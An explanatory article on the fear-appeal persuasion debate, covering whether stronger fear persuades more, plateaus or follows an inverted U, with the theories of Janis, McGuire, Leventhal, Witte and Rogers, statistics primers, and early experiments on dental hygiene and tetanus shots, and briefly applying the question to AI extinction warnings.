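# Does stronger fear always persuade more, or does it backfire past a threshold?

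## What the dispute over fear and persuasion is about

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people to take a recommended action by describing a danger. Fear appeals appear on cigarette packets, in road-safety films, and in campaigns about climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Since 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach tested milder and harsher lectures on dental hygiene, psychologists have argued about what happens as such messages become more frightening. Some expect persuasion to keep rising with fear, while others expect it to rise to a peak and then fall because badly frightened people stop listening.

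The dispute matters in practice because anyone drafting a warning can usually make it milder or harsher, for example, by dropping a photograph or enlarging it, or by giving the death rate or telling the story of one patient who died. Knowing that fear appeals work on the whole is little help with that choice. The writer needs to know what adding more fear will do, given how much the draft already contains.

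### Three possible shapes

Suppose a clinic writes three versions of a leaflet encouraging people to get a flu vaccination. It gives each version to 100 people, gives another 100 no leaflet, and counts how many in each group get vaccinated. These figures are invented.

| Hypothesis | No leaflet | Low fear | Medium fear | High fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Inverted U | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
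| Plateau | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The linear hypothesis is that persuasion keeps rising as fear rises, though not necessarily in a straight line. The inverted-U hypothesis, which many papers call the curvilinear hypothesis, is that persuasion rises up to a moderate level of fear and falls beyond it. Its supporters attribute the fall to defensive avoidance, in which people ignore, deny or disparage a message because it is too frightening. A plateau means that persuasion rises with fear up to a point, after which more fear changes nothing.

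The rows of invented numbers differ only in the last column, and the real theories likewise differ only in what they predict for the strongest fear. *Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, points out that the linear and curvilinear accounts both treat fear as a source of motivation, and both predict that a mildly frightening message will persuade less than a moderately frightening one.

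All three hypotheses in the table predict more vaccinations with the high-fear leaflet than with no leaflet (30, 10 or 20 more). An experiment that compares only those two conditions will therefore show that the leaflet works but provide almost no evidence about which hypothesis is right. Comparing the medium-fear and high-fear leaflets is more useful, because the hypotheses predict a gain, a loss and no change from medium to high fear.

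The dispute has also lasted because "more fear" can mean two things. A between-person comparison tests whether the people who felt most afraid were also the most persuaded. A within-person comparison looks at how one person's fear rises and falls over time, and which pattern goes with persuasion. *Threat Appeals* (2017), a study of 259 people who received a message recommending colon screening, found a rising line in the between-person data and an inverted U in the within-person data, so researchers on opposite sides could both cite it.

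### Less effective is not the same as backfire

A message backfires when it leaves people further from its recommendation than no message, or a control message, would have. In the clinic example, 20 people come without a leaflet, so a leaflet would backfire if fewer than 20 came after receiving it. This doesn't happen in any row of the table. In the inverted-U row, 30 people come after the harshest leaflet, which is fewer than after the medium one but more than with no leaflet, so a clinic that had printed only the harsh version would still benefit from handing it out.

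Diminishing returns are milder still. Each increase in fear adds less persuasion than the one before, and in the limiting case, the plateau, it adds none. A communicator who makes the message harsher at that point wastes some effort and may upset some readers for no purpose, but the message doesn't become less persuasive.

Popular accounts often treat these outcomes as the same, and so do some scholarly ones. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviews 54 studies and groups together the handful in which frightening messages had a negligible or negative effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. That group includes reports of outright backfire, but also a study of Chinese college students in which a message about the negative consequences of skipping a COVID-19 vaccine was less effective than a message about the benefits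 of having it. Both messages argued for vaccination, so the less effective one may still have persuaded people. Only a comparison with a group that saw neither message could show whether it did.

The opposite mistake is to hear that fear appeals do not backfire and conclude that a scarier one must be better. *There is something to fear* (2015), a University of Illinois press account of the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, reports that fear appeals were effective and that the researchers found no evidence of backfire. All three rows of the table are consistent with those findings.

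It also matters which outcome a curve plots. Li (2026), in *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, studied 228 discussion threads about a COVID-19 variant on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and found that the share of negative comments rose and then fell as posts became more fearful. Li did not measure whether anybody became more or less willing to take a precaution, so this inverted U is not evidence for either side of the dispute about persuasion.

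### What goes into a frightening message

*Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014) divides a fear appeal into a part about the threat and a part about the action. Each part has two components, and the flu leaflet can illustrate all four.

Threat consists of severity, which is how bad the harm would be, and susceptibility, which is how likely it is to happen to the recipient. "Flu can put you in hospital" is about severity, while "Students in shared housing catch it every winter" is about susceptibility. A writer can raise either without changing the other. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote two versions of an old breast-cancer message. Both stated that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, and the version with higher susceptibility added "You also run that risk!"

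Efficacy is the reader's belief that something can be done. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works (the vaccine prevents flu). Self-efficacy is the reader's belief that they can carry it out (the clinic is on campus, and the shot is free and takes ten minutes).

Dillard and Anderson ran an experiment with almost exactly this leaflet in 2004. Some students read a high-threat account of influenza, with vivid language and a personal story, while others read a plainer, low-threat account. Everyone then read the same recommendation, which described the benefits of vaccination and explained how to get it free from the university health service. Because the recommendation was the same for everyone, any difference between the groups had to come from the threat account.

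Calling a message frightening can mean two things. Depicted fear is how frightening the message is made to be, and experienced fear is how afraid the recipient feels. Depicted fear does not guarantee experienced fear. Shen and Dillard cite a study of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS in which only two thirds of the fear appeals produced any fear. Three quarters of them changed three or more emotions, so a message that frightens people may also persuade them through anger or sadness.

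Most of the evidence concerns depicted fear. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues covered 248 samples, and the original researchers had measured how afraid participants were in only 71 of them. When a study finds that "high fear" persuaded more people than "low fear", those labels usually describe the messages the experimenters wrote, and the readers' fear is inferred.

### What counts as being persuaded

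Shen and Dillard use "persuasion" for a range of outcomes, three of which recur throughout this literature. An attitude is an evaluation, such as the student's rating of vaccination as wise or foolish, beneficial or harmful. An intention is a plan, which the student might express by agreeing with "I will get vaccinated this month". Behaviour is what the student then does, which researchers can learn by asking or, better, from medical records.

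These outcomes tend to change together, but some are easier to change than others. Of the 13 vaccination studies that measured attitudes towards vaccination, Limbu and Huhmann counted nine (69%) in which the frightening message had a statistically significant effect. For intentions, they counted 18 of 38 (47%). Such counts are crude, since a small study can miss a real effect, but the drop is in the direction one would expect. Few studies measured actual vaccination, and Limbu and Huhmann ask future researchers to do so.

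Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whichever of the three outcomes a study measured into one score. They defend this by arguing that the measures agree closely in samples that have all three, but only 17 of the 248 samples do. A claim that fear "works" may therefore rest on what people thought of a recommendation a few minutes after reading about it.

### How to read the numbers

Researchers measure persuasion on all sorts of scales, so they convert their results to a common unit. The usual one is the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within the groups are spread:

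d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose students rate their intention to get vaccinated from 1 to 7. Readers of the more frightening leaflet average 5.0, readers of the milder one average 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.4. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by 1.4 gives a d of about 0.29. A d of zero means no difference, and in this field a negative d normally means the more frightening message did worse.

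The number was chosen to match the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues reported in 2015 for more frightening messages compared with less frightening ones or none. Jacob Cohen, the statistician who gave the measure its name, called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to Scientifically Sound's *Cohen’s d* (2017), he did so reluctantly and meant the labels for cases where no better basis exists. If scores follow the usual bell curve, then at d = 0.29 a randomly chosen reader of the more frightening message will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92 times in 100, and even there the two groups overlap, as Poldrack (2020) stresses in *Quantifying effects*. An effect of 0.29 matters to a campaign that reaches millions, though it can't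 be seen in any single reader.

Every such estimate comes from a sample, and the 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that arises because another sample would have given a somewhat different answer. For the 0.29, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.35, and effects inside that range fit the data better than effects outside it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and statistics teachers interpret such results, and found misreadings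 in every group.

When testing for a threshold, the width of the confidence interval matters as much as its centre. Suppose an experimenter compares a highly frightening leaflet with a moderate one and gets d = 0, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.3. The data fit a modest gain from the extra fear about as well as a modest loss, so they don't rule out any of the three hypotheses. It would be a mistake to report that the extra fear made no difference and conclude that persuasion plateaus. Greenland and colleagues list this among the common errors, because a result that is not statistically significant does not show that there was no effect.

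A meta-analysis combines studies to narrow the confidence interval. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe it as typically having two stages. The analyst first expresses each study's result in the same unit, such as d, and then takes a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. The standard weight is 1 divided by the square of the study's standard error, which is also used to calculate the confidence interval. If a large experiment has d = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1, and a small one has d = 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2, their weights are 100 and 25. The combined estimate is (0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 25) / 125 = 0.18, compared with 0.30 for a plain average.

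Averaging across studies can hide opposite effects. If extra fear helped in half the studies (d = 0.4) and hurt in the other half (d = −0.4), an equally weighted average would be zero. The result would look like a plateau, even though extra fear had an effect in every study. Deeks and colleagues warn that meta-analyses can be seriously misleading when analysts neglect this sort of variation. An average also can't supply a comparison that the original experimenters never made. A thousand studies comparing harsh leaflets with no leaflet would show very precisely whether fear appeals work, but would not locate a peak in persuasion.

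### Why AI extinction warnings raise the question sharply

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. No warning can describe a worse outcome, so these messages belong in the table's far-right column for depicted severity, the only column where the hypotheses make different predictions. If the linear hypothesis is right, writers have no persuasive reason to tone these warnings down. If the inverted U is right, the warnings may fail to persuade some people whom a more moderate message would have persuaded. If persuasion plateaus, the grimmest details don't make the warnings any more persuasive.

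Most of the evidence comes from messages about personal health and safety rather than extinction. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted their studies' topics into dental hygiene, driving safety, HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, drinking and drugs, smoking, cancer prevention, disease prevention and general safety, plus one category for environment and society and another for the remainder. In 89 of the 248 samples, participants saw messages that mentioned death, but it was generally their own death, from a cause they could do something about. Someone frightened by a flu leaflet can get vaccinated within days, whereas someone frightened by an extinction warning can write to a legislator or support a law but is still exposed to whatever companies and governments decide.

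Experimenters have evidently been able to frighten people a good deal. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals* compares experimental messages with wars, hurricanes and other adverse events, and puts the fear from the messages at 2.15 in standardised units and the fear from the real events at 2.01. This seems to weaken an old worry about applying laboratory results to very dire messages, which is that ethics committees will not let experimenters terrify people, so the experiments never reach the highest levels of fear. The comparison does not show whether an extinction warning would frighten people more than the experimental messages did, because the scale of a depicted danger does not determine how much fear a reader feels, and a sentence about the whole of humanity may leave someone calmer than a photograph of one patient.

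## Theories that predict a turning point, and theories that do not

The three curves describe how persuasion might change as fear rises, but not why. To judge whether a message is already past the peak, or whether there is a peak, a writer needs a theory of why fear persuades people and why it might stop doing so. Psychologists have proposed several since 1953. In most of those that predict a turning point, fear has two effects at once, one that helps persuasion and one that hinders it.

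### Fear as a drive

Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley set out the oldest of these accounts, the drive model, in 1953. They treated fear as an unpleasant state, like hunger or thirst, that people want to end. Shen and Dillard explain that, in this model, relief from fear changes people's minds, not the fear itself. Relief is rewarding, so people learn to repeat whatever brought it.

Suppose a student reads the flu leaflet, and the story of a patient in intensive care frightens her. She looks for a way to stop the feeling. She reads that the clinic is on campus, pictures herself going on Tuesday, and feels better. The relief rewards that plan, so she is more likely to carry it out. Now suppose the leaflet is harsher, and she is still afraid after reading the same paragraph about the clinic. She puts the leaflet down or decides that it exaggerates, which also brings relief, so she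 learns to avoid leaflets about flu.

More fear makes a leaflet's reader more eager for relief, but it also makes the leaflet's recommendation less likely to provide that relief. The turning point comes where the recommendation can no longer reduce her fear, so it depends on how reassuring the leaflet is as well as how frightening it is.

Hovland and his colleagues allowed for both acceptance and defensive avoidance, but later writers often kept only one of the two. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, use "drive explanation" for a simpler version of the theory in which people always relieve their fear by accepting the message, so more fear always persuades more. They contrast it with a "resistance explanation", in which defensive avoidance grows with fear from the start, so the mildest message persuades most.

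Defensive avoidance can take several forms. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, described smokers who denied the evidence, believed they would be the exception, or laughed the danger off. The Tobacco Institute encouraged denial by ordering 600,000 reprints of a 1968 article in the magazine *True* that presented the danger of smoking as an open question, and having them sent to doctors, teachers and other influential people. Stuteville contrasted smoking with cranberries, whose sales collapsed after a cancer scare in the late 1950s. Shoppers could easily eat something else, so they had no need to explain the danger away.

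### Janis's family of curves

In 1967 Janis turned the drive model into an explicit inverted U. In the version he published with Howard Leventhal in 1968, people at low fear dismiss the warning with blanket reassurances. At moderate fear, they take the danger seriously but are calm enough to consider a plausible precaution. At high fear, they become preoccupied with the danger and protect themselves through denial, detachment and rationalisation.

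Janis thought the curve would vary. The peak might come at a lower level of fear for an anxious person than for a calm one, and the curve might be taller or wider depending on the message, the source and the situation. Shen and Dillard give the example of a credible communicator. Readers who trust a doctor may find her description of flu more frightening than a stranger's, but her promise that the vaccine works may also calm them more.

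Janis's version also changed the question, from the drive model's account of how fear rises and then falls within one person to what level of fear suits each kind of person. Shen and Dillard point out that the sequence within one person was then neglected. Because the suitable level differs between people, "moderate" fear has no fixed meaning for a campaign. A leaflet that is just frightening enough for a calm student could be too frightening for her anxious roommate.

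### McGuire's two factors

William McGuire's account, from 1968 and 1969, reduces the inverted U to a multiplication. A message has to get past two obstacles. One is reception, which Chaiken (1980) defines as attention and comprehension, and the other is yielding, or accepting what one has taken in. If we treat each as a probability, then

persuasion = reception × yielding

A leaflet can fail because a reader understands it but accepts none of it, or because a reader who would have agreed stops reading at a frightening photograph.

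Fear affects both reception and yielding. In Boster and Mongeau's summary, it acts as a drive that makes people more likely to yield and as a cue that makes them more likely to resist. The invented figures below assume that people resist by looking away, which lowers reception. Fear, f, runs from 0 for the calmest leaflet anyone would print to 1 for the most frightening. Yielding is 0.2 + 0.8f, and reception falls steeply in one case (1 − 0.8f) and gently in the other (1 − 0.2f).

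| Fear (f) | Yielding | Reception, steep fall | Persuasion, steep fall | Reception, gentle fall | Persuasion, gentle fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

When reception falls steeply as fear increases, persuasion rises from 0.20 to 0.36 and then returns to 0.20, forming an inverted U. When reception falls gently, persuasion rises throughout, from 0.20 to 0.54 to 0.80. Fear drives away some readers in both cases, but more fear still increases persuasion as long as yielding rises by a larger proportion than reception falls. With this yielding line, persuasion peaks within the range only if reception drops by more than about 0.44 between the calmest leaflet and the most frightening.

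There is still a turning point in the gentle case. Yielding has reached 1 at the right-hand end and can go no higher, so any further fear would only cost readers. But no leaflet gets that far. An experimenter who tested every printable leaflet would find a steady rise, and McGuire could still be right about how fear works. (His own functions were exponential. The straight lines here just make the arithmetic easier.)

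The steep case also explains a prediction that Stuteville attributes to McGuire, that fear helps persuade unconcerned people but makes already worried people harder to persuade. A leaflet that adds 0.5 to a reader's fear would move an unconcerned student from 0 to 0.5, raising her chance of being persuaded from 0.20 to 0.36. It would move a student already at 0.5 to 1, lowering his chance from 0.36 to 0.20.

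Kenneth Higbee proposed another multiplicative theory in 1970, which multiplies the severity of the harm by its probability. Boster and Mongeau report his suggestion that as a message becomes more frightening, the harm seems worse but also less likely. Stuteville gives a possible example: high-school students knew that poor brushing rarely led to the consequences shown in Janis and Feshbach's dental lecture. If harsh messages fail for this reason, the problem is disbelief rather than too much fear, and good evidence that the harm happens might persuade people more than a gentler photograph.

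### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1970 Leventhal proposed the parallel response model, which separates two responses to a frightening message. In danger control, people treat the threat as a problem to solve, so the student looks up the clinic's opening hours. In fear control, they try to manage the feeling, so she turns on the television. Both processes can run at the same time and interfere with each other, and the message persuades if danger control is stronger.

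It is harder to say what Leventhal's model predicts about a harsher leaflet. Shen and Dillard conclude that, other things being equal, the most frightened people should be the least persuaded. In 1974, Brian Sternthal and Samuel Craig derived an inverted U from the same model by assuming that danger control leads at moderate fear and that fear control disrupts it at high fear. Leventhal wrote, in a passage quoted by Boster and Mongeau, that "for the most part there will be positive associations between fear and persuasion". That was his expectation, but it can't settle what the model implies, because he never specified what sets off each process.

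In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when fear makes people reject a message. In this model, fear itself causes the rejection, and whether fear takes over depends on people's beliefs about the threat and about what they can do.

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two appraisals. People first judge the threat, and if it seems trivial or remote, they do not make the second appraisal, however easy the remedy is. In 1988, American health officials urged the occupants of 80 million homes to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but most people assumed their own homes were safe and did nothing.

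If the threat seems serious, people weigh it against efficacy. As long as efficacy is greater, they control the danger, and a more serious threat makes them more willing to act. Once threat exceeds efficacy, at what Witte calls the critical point, they start to control their fear instead. Someone with high efficacy never reaches that point, so persuasion keeps rising with threat. Someone with very low efficacy reaches it at once. For someone in between, persuasion rises and then falls, forming an inverted U.

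Witte gives a numerical example about AIDS and condoms. Two people each have a threat score of 22, the sum of four ratings from 1 to 7. The first person's four efficacy ratings add up to 7. Subtracting threat from efficacy gives −15, so the model predicts denial or avoidance. The second person has an efficacy score of 23, which gives +1, so the model predicts that this person will take precautions.

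The second person is close to the critical point. A harsher message that raised threat to 24 and left efficacy at 23 would change the difference from +1 to −1. If the same message also explained condom use well enough to raise efficacy to 26, the difference would be +2, and the person would be further from the critical point than before, despite the added threat. So no fixed amount of fear is too much in this model.

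Outside this simplified example, Witte first converts threat and efficacy to standard scores, which show how far each person is from the sample's average. The average difference between the two scores is then zero in every sample, however frightened people are, so the formula will usually class about half of them as controlling their fear. In Witte's two pilot studies, the splits were 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. A campaign can use these scores to compare people within a group, but not to judge whether its audience as a whole has passed the critical point.

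Witte's examples of fear control include angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor. This classification makes sense if each resident can take the recommended action alone, but if only a company or a government can remove the danger, a protest may be the most practical form of danger control available.

### Why a linear account needs no theory of fear

A more serious and more likely danger gives people a better reason to act, whether or not they feel afraid. Suppose a student believes that flu would make her miserable for 10 days, that she has a 1 in 5 chance of catching it, and that the vaccine would halve that chance. Vaccination would then spare her 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 day of misery on average. If she is willing to make the trip to the clinic only to avoid at least 1.5 days of misery, she stays at home. If a leaflet then convinces her that flu would make her miserable for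 20 days, vaccination would spare her 2 days on average, so she goes.

In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), Ronald Rogers named three components of a fear appeal: severity, probability and response efficacy. These multiply to produce protection motivation, and the stronger that motivation, the more closely people follow the advice. Rogers presented the theory as a special case of expectancy-value theories, in which people choose according to how much they value an outcome and how likely they think it is.

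In this calculation, persuasion does not fall when severity rises and the other two components stay the same, but it can level off. Once the student has decided to go to the clinic, a grimmer account of flu would not change that decision. Across a population, persuasion would rise as long as the harsher leaflet pushed more people past their own thresholds for going, and then plateau.

Rogers and Witte disagree about what happens when a message offers no effective response. Rogers's theory multiplies by efficacy, so a message with zero efficacy produces no motivation to act. Witte predicts that people will turn against the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two similar hypotheses. The strong one is that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, and the weak one is that they only work less well than fear appeals with such statements.

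Rogers's theory also makes any positive result harder to interpret. A leaflet that describes flu more vividly and gives a higher estimate of the risk both frightens readers more and gives them more reason to get vaccinated. If more of them do, some may have acted out of fear and others after weighing the risk.

### What would count against each theory

According to the drive model, people accept advice because it relieves their fear, so fear must fall after it has risen. If people who are still frightened at the end accept the advice as readily as people who have calmed down, relief can't be what persuades them. In Dillard and Anderson's flu-leaflet experiment, *The role of fear in persuasion* (2004), the rise and peak of fear predicted persuasion but the decline did not, which is some evidence against the model.

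Boster and Mongeau add a test of the simpler version, in which a message changes attitudes only by frightening people. The test uses correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things go together. If depicted fear correlates 0.3 with experienced fear, and experienced fear correlates 0.7 with attitude, then depicted fear should correlate 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with attitude. If a researcher found 0.5 instead, the message would have to be changing attitudes in some other way as well.

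The key measurement for testing McGuire's theory is reception. If the harshest leaflet persuades fewer people than the moderate one, but its readers paid as much attention and understood as much, falling reception can't explain the difference. Early studies in which fear changed opinions found no matching change in how much of the argument people retained. This is some evidence against McGuire's theory, but retention is an imperfect measure of reception because people can follow an argument and forget it soon afterwards.

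A drop in persuasion as fear rose from moderate to high would count against Rogers's theory only if readers' beliefs about severity, probability and efficacy stayed the same. If readers found the harshest leaflet far-fetched, they would judge the danger less likely, and Rogers's theory would also predict the drop.

Witte's model predicts more specifically that the same increase in threat should make a message more persuasive to confident readers and less persuasive to readers who feel helpless. Experiments that vary threat and efficacy together can test this, but only if researchers measure both separately from the outcome. If they infer from a message's failure that threat exceeded efficacy, no result could count against the model. Boster and Mongeau make a similar complaint about Leventhal's version, which they call "unfalsifiable in principle" because it allows every outcome without specifying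 when to expect each.

Janis's family of curves can also be made to fit any result, because the peak moves with the reader, the source and the situation, and a defender can place it after seeing the result. If a harsher leaflet persuades more people than a milder one, the defender can say that both lay to the left of the peak. If it persuades fewer, the defender can say that both lay to the right, and if there is no difference, that they lay on opposite sides of it.

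Boster and Mongeau anticipated this defence and judged the curvilinear theories wrong rather than untestable. They argued that if experiments had merely sampled different sides of one curve, persuasion should rise from low to moderate fear and fall from moderate to high fear. As counterexamples, they cited a 1966 experiment by Godwin Chu in which persuasion rose from moderate to high fear, and two by Janis and his colleagues in which it fell from low to moderate fear.

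Their reply depends on knowing which messages were moderate. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that one study's "moderate" may be another's "low", so they require at least three levels of fear within the same study. Even three levels could all lie on one side of the peak, so a defender of Janis has to make a testable prediction beforehand. Janis's theory allows the best level of fear to differ between anxious and calm people. Researchers could therefore measure anxiety first, predict that the curve will turn down earlier for anxious readers than for calm ones, and then show everyone the same range of messages.

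## The first experiments, 1953 to 1970

*Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (1953) started the dispute. Janis and Feshbach gave high-school students three versions of a lecture on dental hygiene. The mildest version changed the most habits and the harshest changed the fewest, so the results did not form an inverted U, in which moderate fear persuades most. Janis proposed the inverted U in 1967, after other researchers had found that harsher messages persuaded more.

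### The dental lecture

Janis and Feshbach divided 200 students in Connecticut into four groups of 50. Three groups each heard a different version of a recorded 15-minute lecture on tooth decay, illustrated with slides. All three versions had the same speaker, the same facts about decay and the same advice on brushing. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, and told the students that this could happen to them. The moderate version described the same dangers in a factual, impersonal way, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The fourth group, the control, heard a talk about the human eye.

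The students filled in one questionnaire a week before the lecture, another straight after it and a third a week later. Festinger (1964) reports the main results in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*. "Worried" here means somewhat or very worried about decayed teeth and diseased gums. The last column gives the share of students whose answers a week later had moved towards the recommended way of brushing.

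| Lecture | Worried before | Worried straight after | Improved their brushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34% | 76% | 28% |
| Moderate | 24% | 50% | 44% |
| Minimal | 22% | 46% | 50% |
| Control | 30% | 38% | 22% |

The strong lecture worried students the most and improved their brushing the least. It did not backfire, since slightly more students improved after it than in the control group (14 compared with 11), but Janis and Feshbach found no significant change in the habits of the students who heard it.

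The decline looks steady, though 50 students per group is too few to be sure of its shape. The gap between the minimal and strong lectures is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 41). The gap between the minimal and moderate lectures is only 6 points, or three students (95% confidence interval about −14 to 26). So the strong lecture probably did worse than the minimal one, but the moderate lecture could have been better or worse than either. The moderate and minimal lectures also left almost the same number of students worried (25 and 23), so the experiment came closer to testing two levels of experienced fear than three.

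Students learned the facts equally well from all three lectures and came away with the same beliefs about what a good toothbrush looks like. Those who heard the strong version rated their lecture more interesting than the other groups did, but they also disliked it more and complained more about its content.

A week after the lecture, Janis and Feshbach exposed the students to a message that contradicted its main theme. The minimal-fear group resisted this message best, while Stuteville describes the strong-fear group as easily switched. This result may matter more to a campaign than the brushing figures, because most audiences eventually hear opposing messages. Stern (1970) reports in *Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions* that fewer students in the strong-fear group called the lecture authoritative or used its arguments in their written comments.

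Janis and Feshbach blamed defensive avoidance, caused by tension that the lecture's reassurances had not relieved. Festinger thought this might be right, but saw little evidence that the strong lecture had aroused strong fear. A student can tick "very worried" about gum disease without being frightened enough to stop listening.

Festinger also pointed out that people often change their opinions without changing their behaviour, even when nobody has tried to frighten them. In one experiment, mothers read a pamphlet that recommended starting toilet training at 24 months. Right after reading it, they favoured starting 2.3 months later than they had before. A year later, among the mothers who had begun training, those who had read the pamphlet had started 1.2 months later than they first intended, compared with 2.0 months for those who had never seen it. The pamphlet contained no threat, so the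 strong lecture's failure to change habits doesn't by itself show that fear was the obstacle.

### Resistance to a message about smoking

Janis looked for the resistance itself in a second experiment. In *An Experimental Study of Psychological Resistances to Fear Arousing Communications*, Janis and Terwilliger (1962) interviewed 25 men and six women about their smoking habits, then gave each a high-threat or low-threat version of a message against smoking. The high-threat version changed attitudes less. People who read it also repeated fewer of its arguments when they paraphrased the message, which Janis and Terwilliger took as a sign that strong fear had motivated these readers to resist.

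Stern lists this experiment among several in which fear did not affect how much information people recalled. If the high-threat readers remembered as much as the others but repeated fewer arguments, resistance explains the result better than inattention. They may also have been reluctant to repeat the harsher version because they found it less believable, rather than because they were too afraid.

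The bigger problem is that the sample had only 31 people. If about half of them read each version and the two versions were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce a d larger than 0.36, in either direction, in about a third of such experiments. Stern also cites two 1964 studies, one by Patricia Niles and one by Niles and Howard Leventhal, that found no relationship between defensive reactions and rejection of the message.

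### Tetanus shots

The best-known contrary results came from Leventhal's research on tetanus. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, gave Yale seniors messages about tetanus that varied both in how frightening they were and in whether they came with a specific plan for getting the free injection or only a general recommendation.

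The milder booklet described the disease dispassionately, while the harsher one used dramatic descriptions and pictures of urinary catheters and tracheotomy scars. The specific plan included a campus map. In the business blog Anecdote's account, only 3% of students got vaccinated within a month when the booklet had no map, and Leventhal then repeated the failed experiment with the map added. The researchers' abstract, however, describes a single study that varied fear and instructions together.

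Students who received the more frightening message had more favourable attitudes to vaccination and stronger intentions to get the shot. Significantly more students got vaccinated if they had specific instructions. The level of fear made no difference to vaccination, although some arousal was necessary for students to act at all. The experiment therefore supports the view that stronger fear increases intentions, but its effect on vaccination looks more like a plateau. The evidence for the plateau is weaker, because a modest effect of fear is easy to miss when few people get vaccinated.

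Two more tetanus experiments followed in 1966. In one, James Dabbs and Leventhal found that stronger fear increased both intentions and actual vaccinations. They also told some students that the injection was more painful, or less than perfectly effective, but neither detail made a difference. Leventhal, Jones and Trembly ran the other experiment. According to Stern, stronger fear increased both intentions and vaccinations there too, but Fukada (1984), in *Influence of Topics, Media, Subjects and Criteria on Persuasive Effectiveness*, classifies it as showing no effect of fear on either.

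The average result of the Dabbs and Leventhal experiment hid a difference between students. Rosenthal (1997), in *A new perspective on the relation between fear and persuasion*, reports that the high-fear message strengthened the intentions of students with high self-esteem and weakened the intentions of those with low self-esteem. Michael Goldstein's 1959 dental experiment had a similar pattern. Boster and Mongeau calculate that more fear made no difference to students who tended to face up to threats (a correlation of −0.01 with attitude change) and somewhat reduced persuasion among those who tended to avoid them (−0.25). These results fit Janis's idea that the best level of fear varies from person to person. But each experiment compared only a milder message with a harsher one, so neither could show persuasion rising and then falling as fear increased.

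Janis used the tetanus results to revise his theory. He argued that a specific plan gives frightened people an effective way to cope, which raises the level of fear at which persuasion peaks. If so, a harsher message should persuade more when it comes with a plan. Boster and Mongeau checked whether this held for attitudes in three of Leventhal's experiments, which had about 700 participants in total. The 1965 experiment provided almost no support (an interaction effect of 0.02, on the same scale as a correlation), and the one by Leventhal, Jones and Trembly provided some (0.14). The third, a 1967 experiment on smoking, apparently showed no significant effect.

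The evidence that plans help people act is better. Stern counts two tetanus experiments in which students given specific instructions were more likely to get the injection, and two smoking experiments in which smokers given them reported cutting down more.

### A professor and a high-school sophomore

Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller suspected in 1965 that a frightening message would persuade more than a mild one if it came from a credible speaker and threatened the listener's family. They tested this on 90 members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan, according to *The Use Of Fear Appeals*, a summary of their experiment.

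The parents listened to a taped interview in favour of community fallout shelters instead of family ones. The harsher version included 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse and children. Hewgill and Miller introduced the speaker to some groups as a professor of nuclear research and to others as a high-school sophomore who had learned about the subject while writing a term paper.

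The harsher version changed attitudes more than the milder one when the professor was speaking, but there was no significant difference when the sophomore was. The harsher version also did not make the sophomore's listeners significantly more anxious, so this half of the experiment could not test whether fear persuades people who distrust the speaker. It suggests that describing a nuclear attack does not reliably frighten people who doubt that the speaker knows much about the subject.

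A significant effect for one speaker and a non-significant effect for the other also do not show that the two effects differ. Boster and Mongeau compared them directly and found an interaction between fear and credibility of only 0.04. The interactions were also small in two later experiments on credibility (0.00 and 0.10) after they excluded conditions with no named speaker or no message. Hewgill and Miller showed that a harsher message can persuade more than a milder one, which few experimenters had reported by 1965, but they did not show that credibility determines which one works better.

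### Reported and actual toothbrushing

Janis and Feshbach had relied on students' own reports of how they brushed their teeth. This could have biased the comparison, because students who disliked the strong lecture may have been less inclined to say they had followed its advice. Festinger raised another possibility, that students who heard any of the lectures had learned which answers the researchers approved of. That could explain why all three groups improved more than the control group, but not the differences among them.

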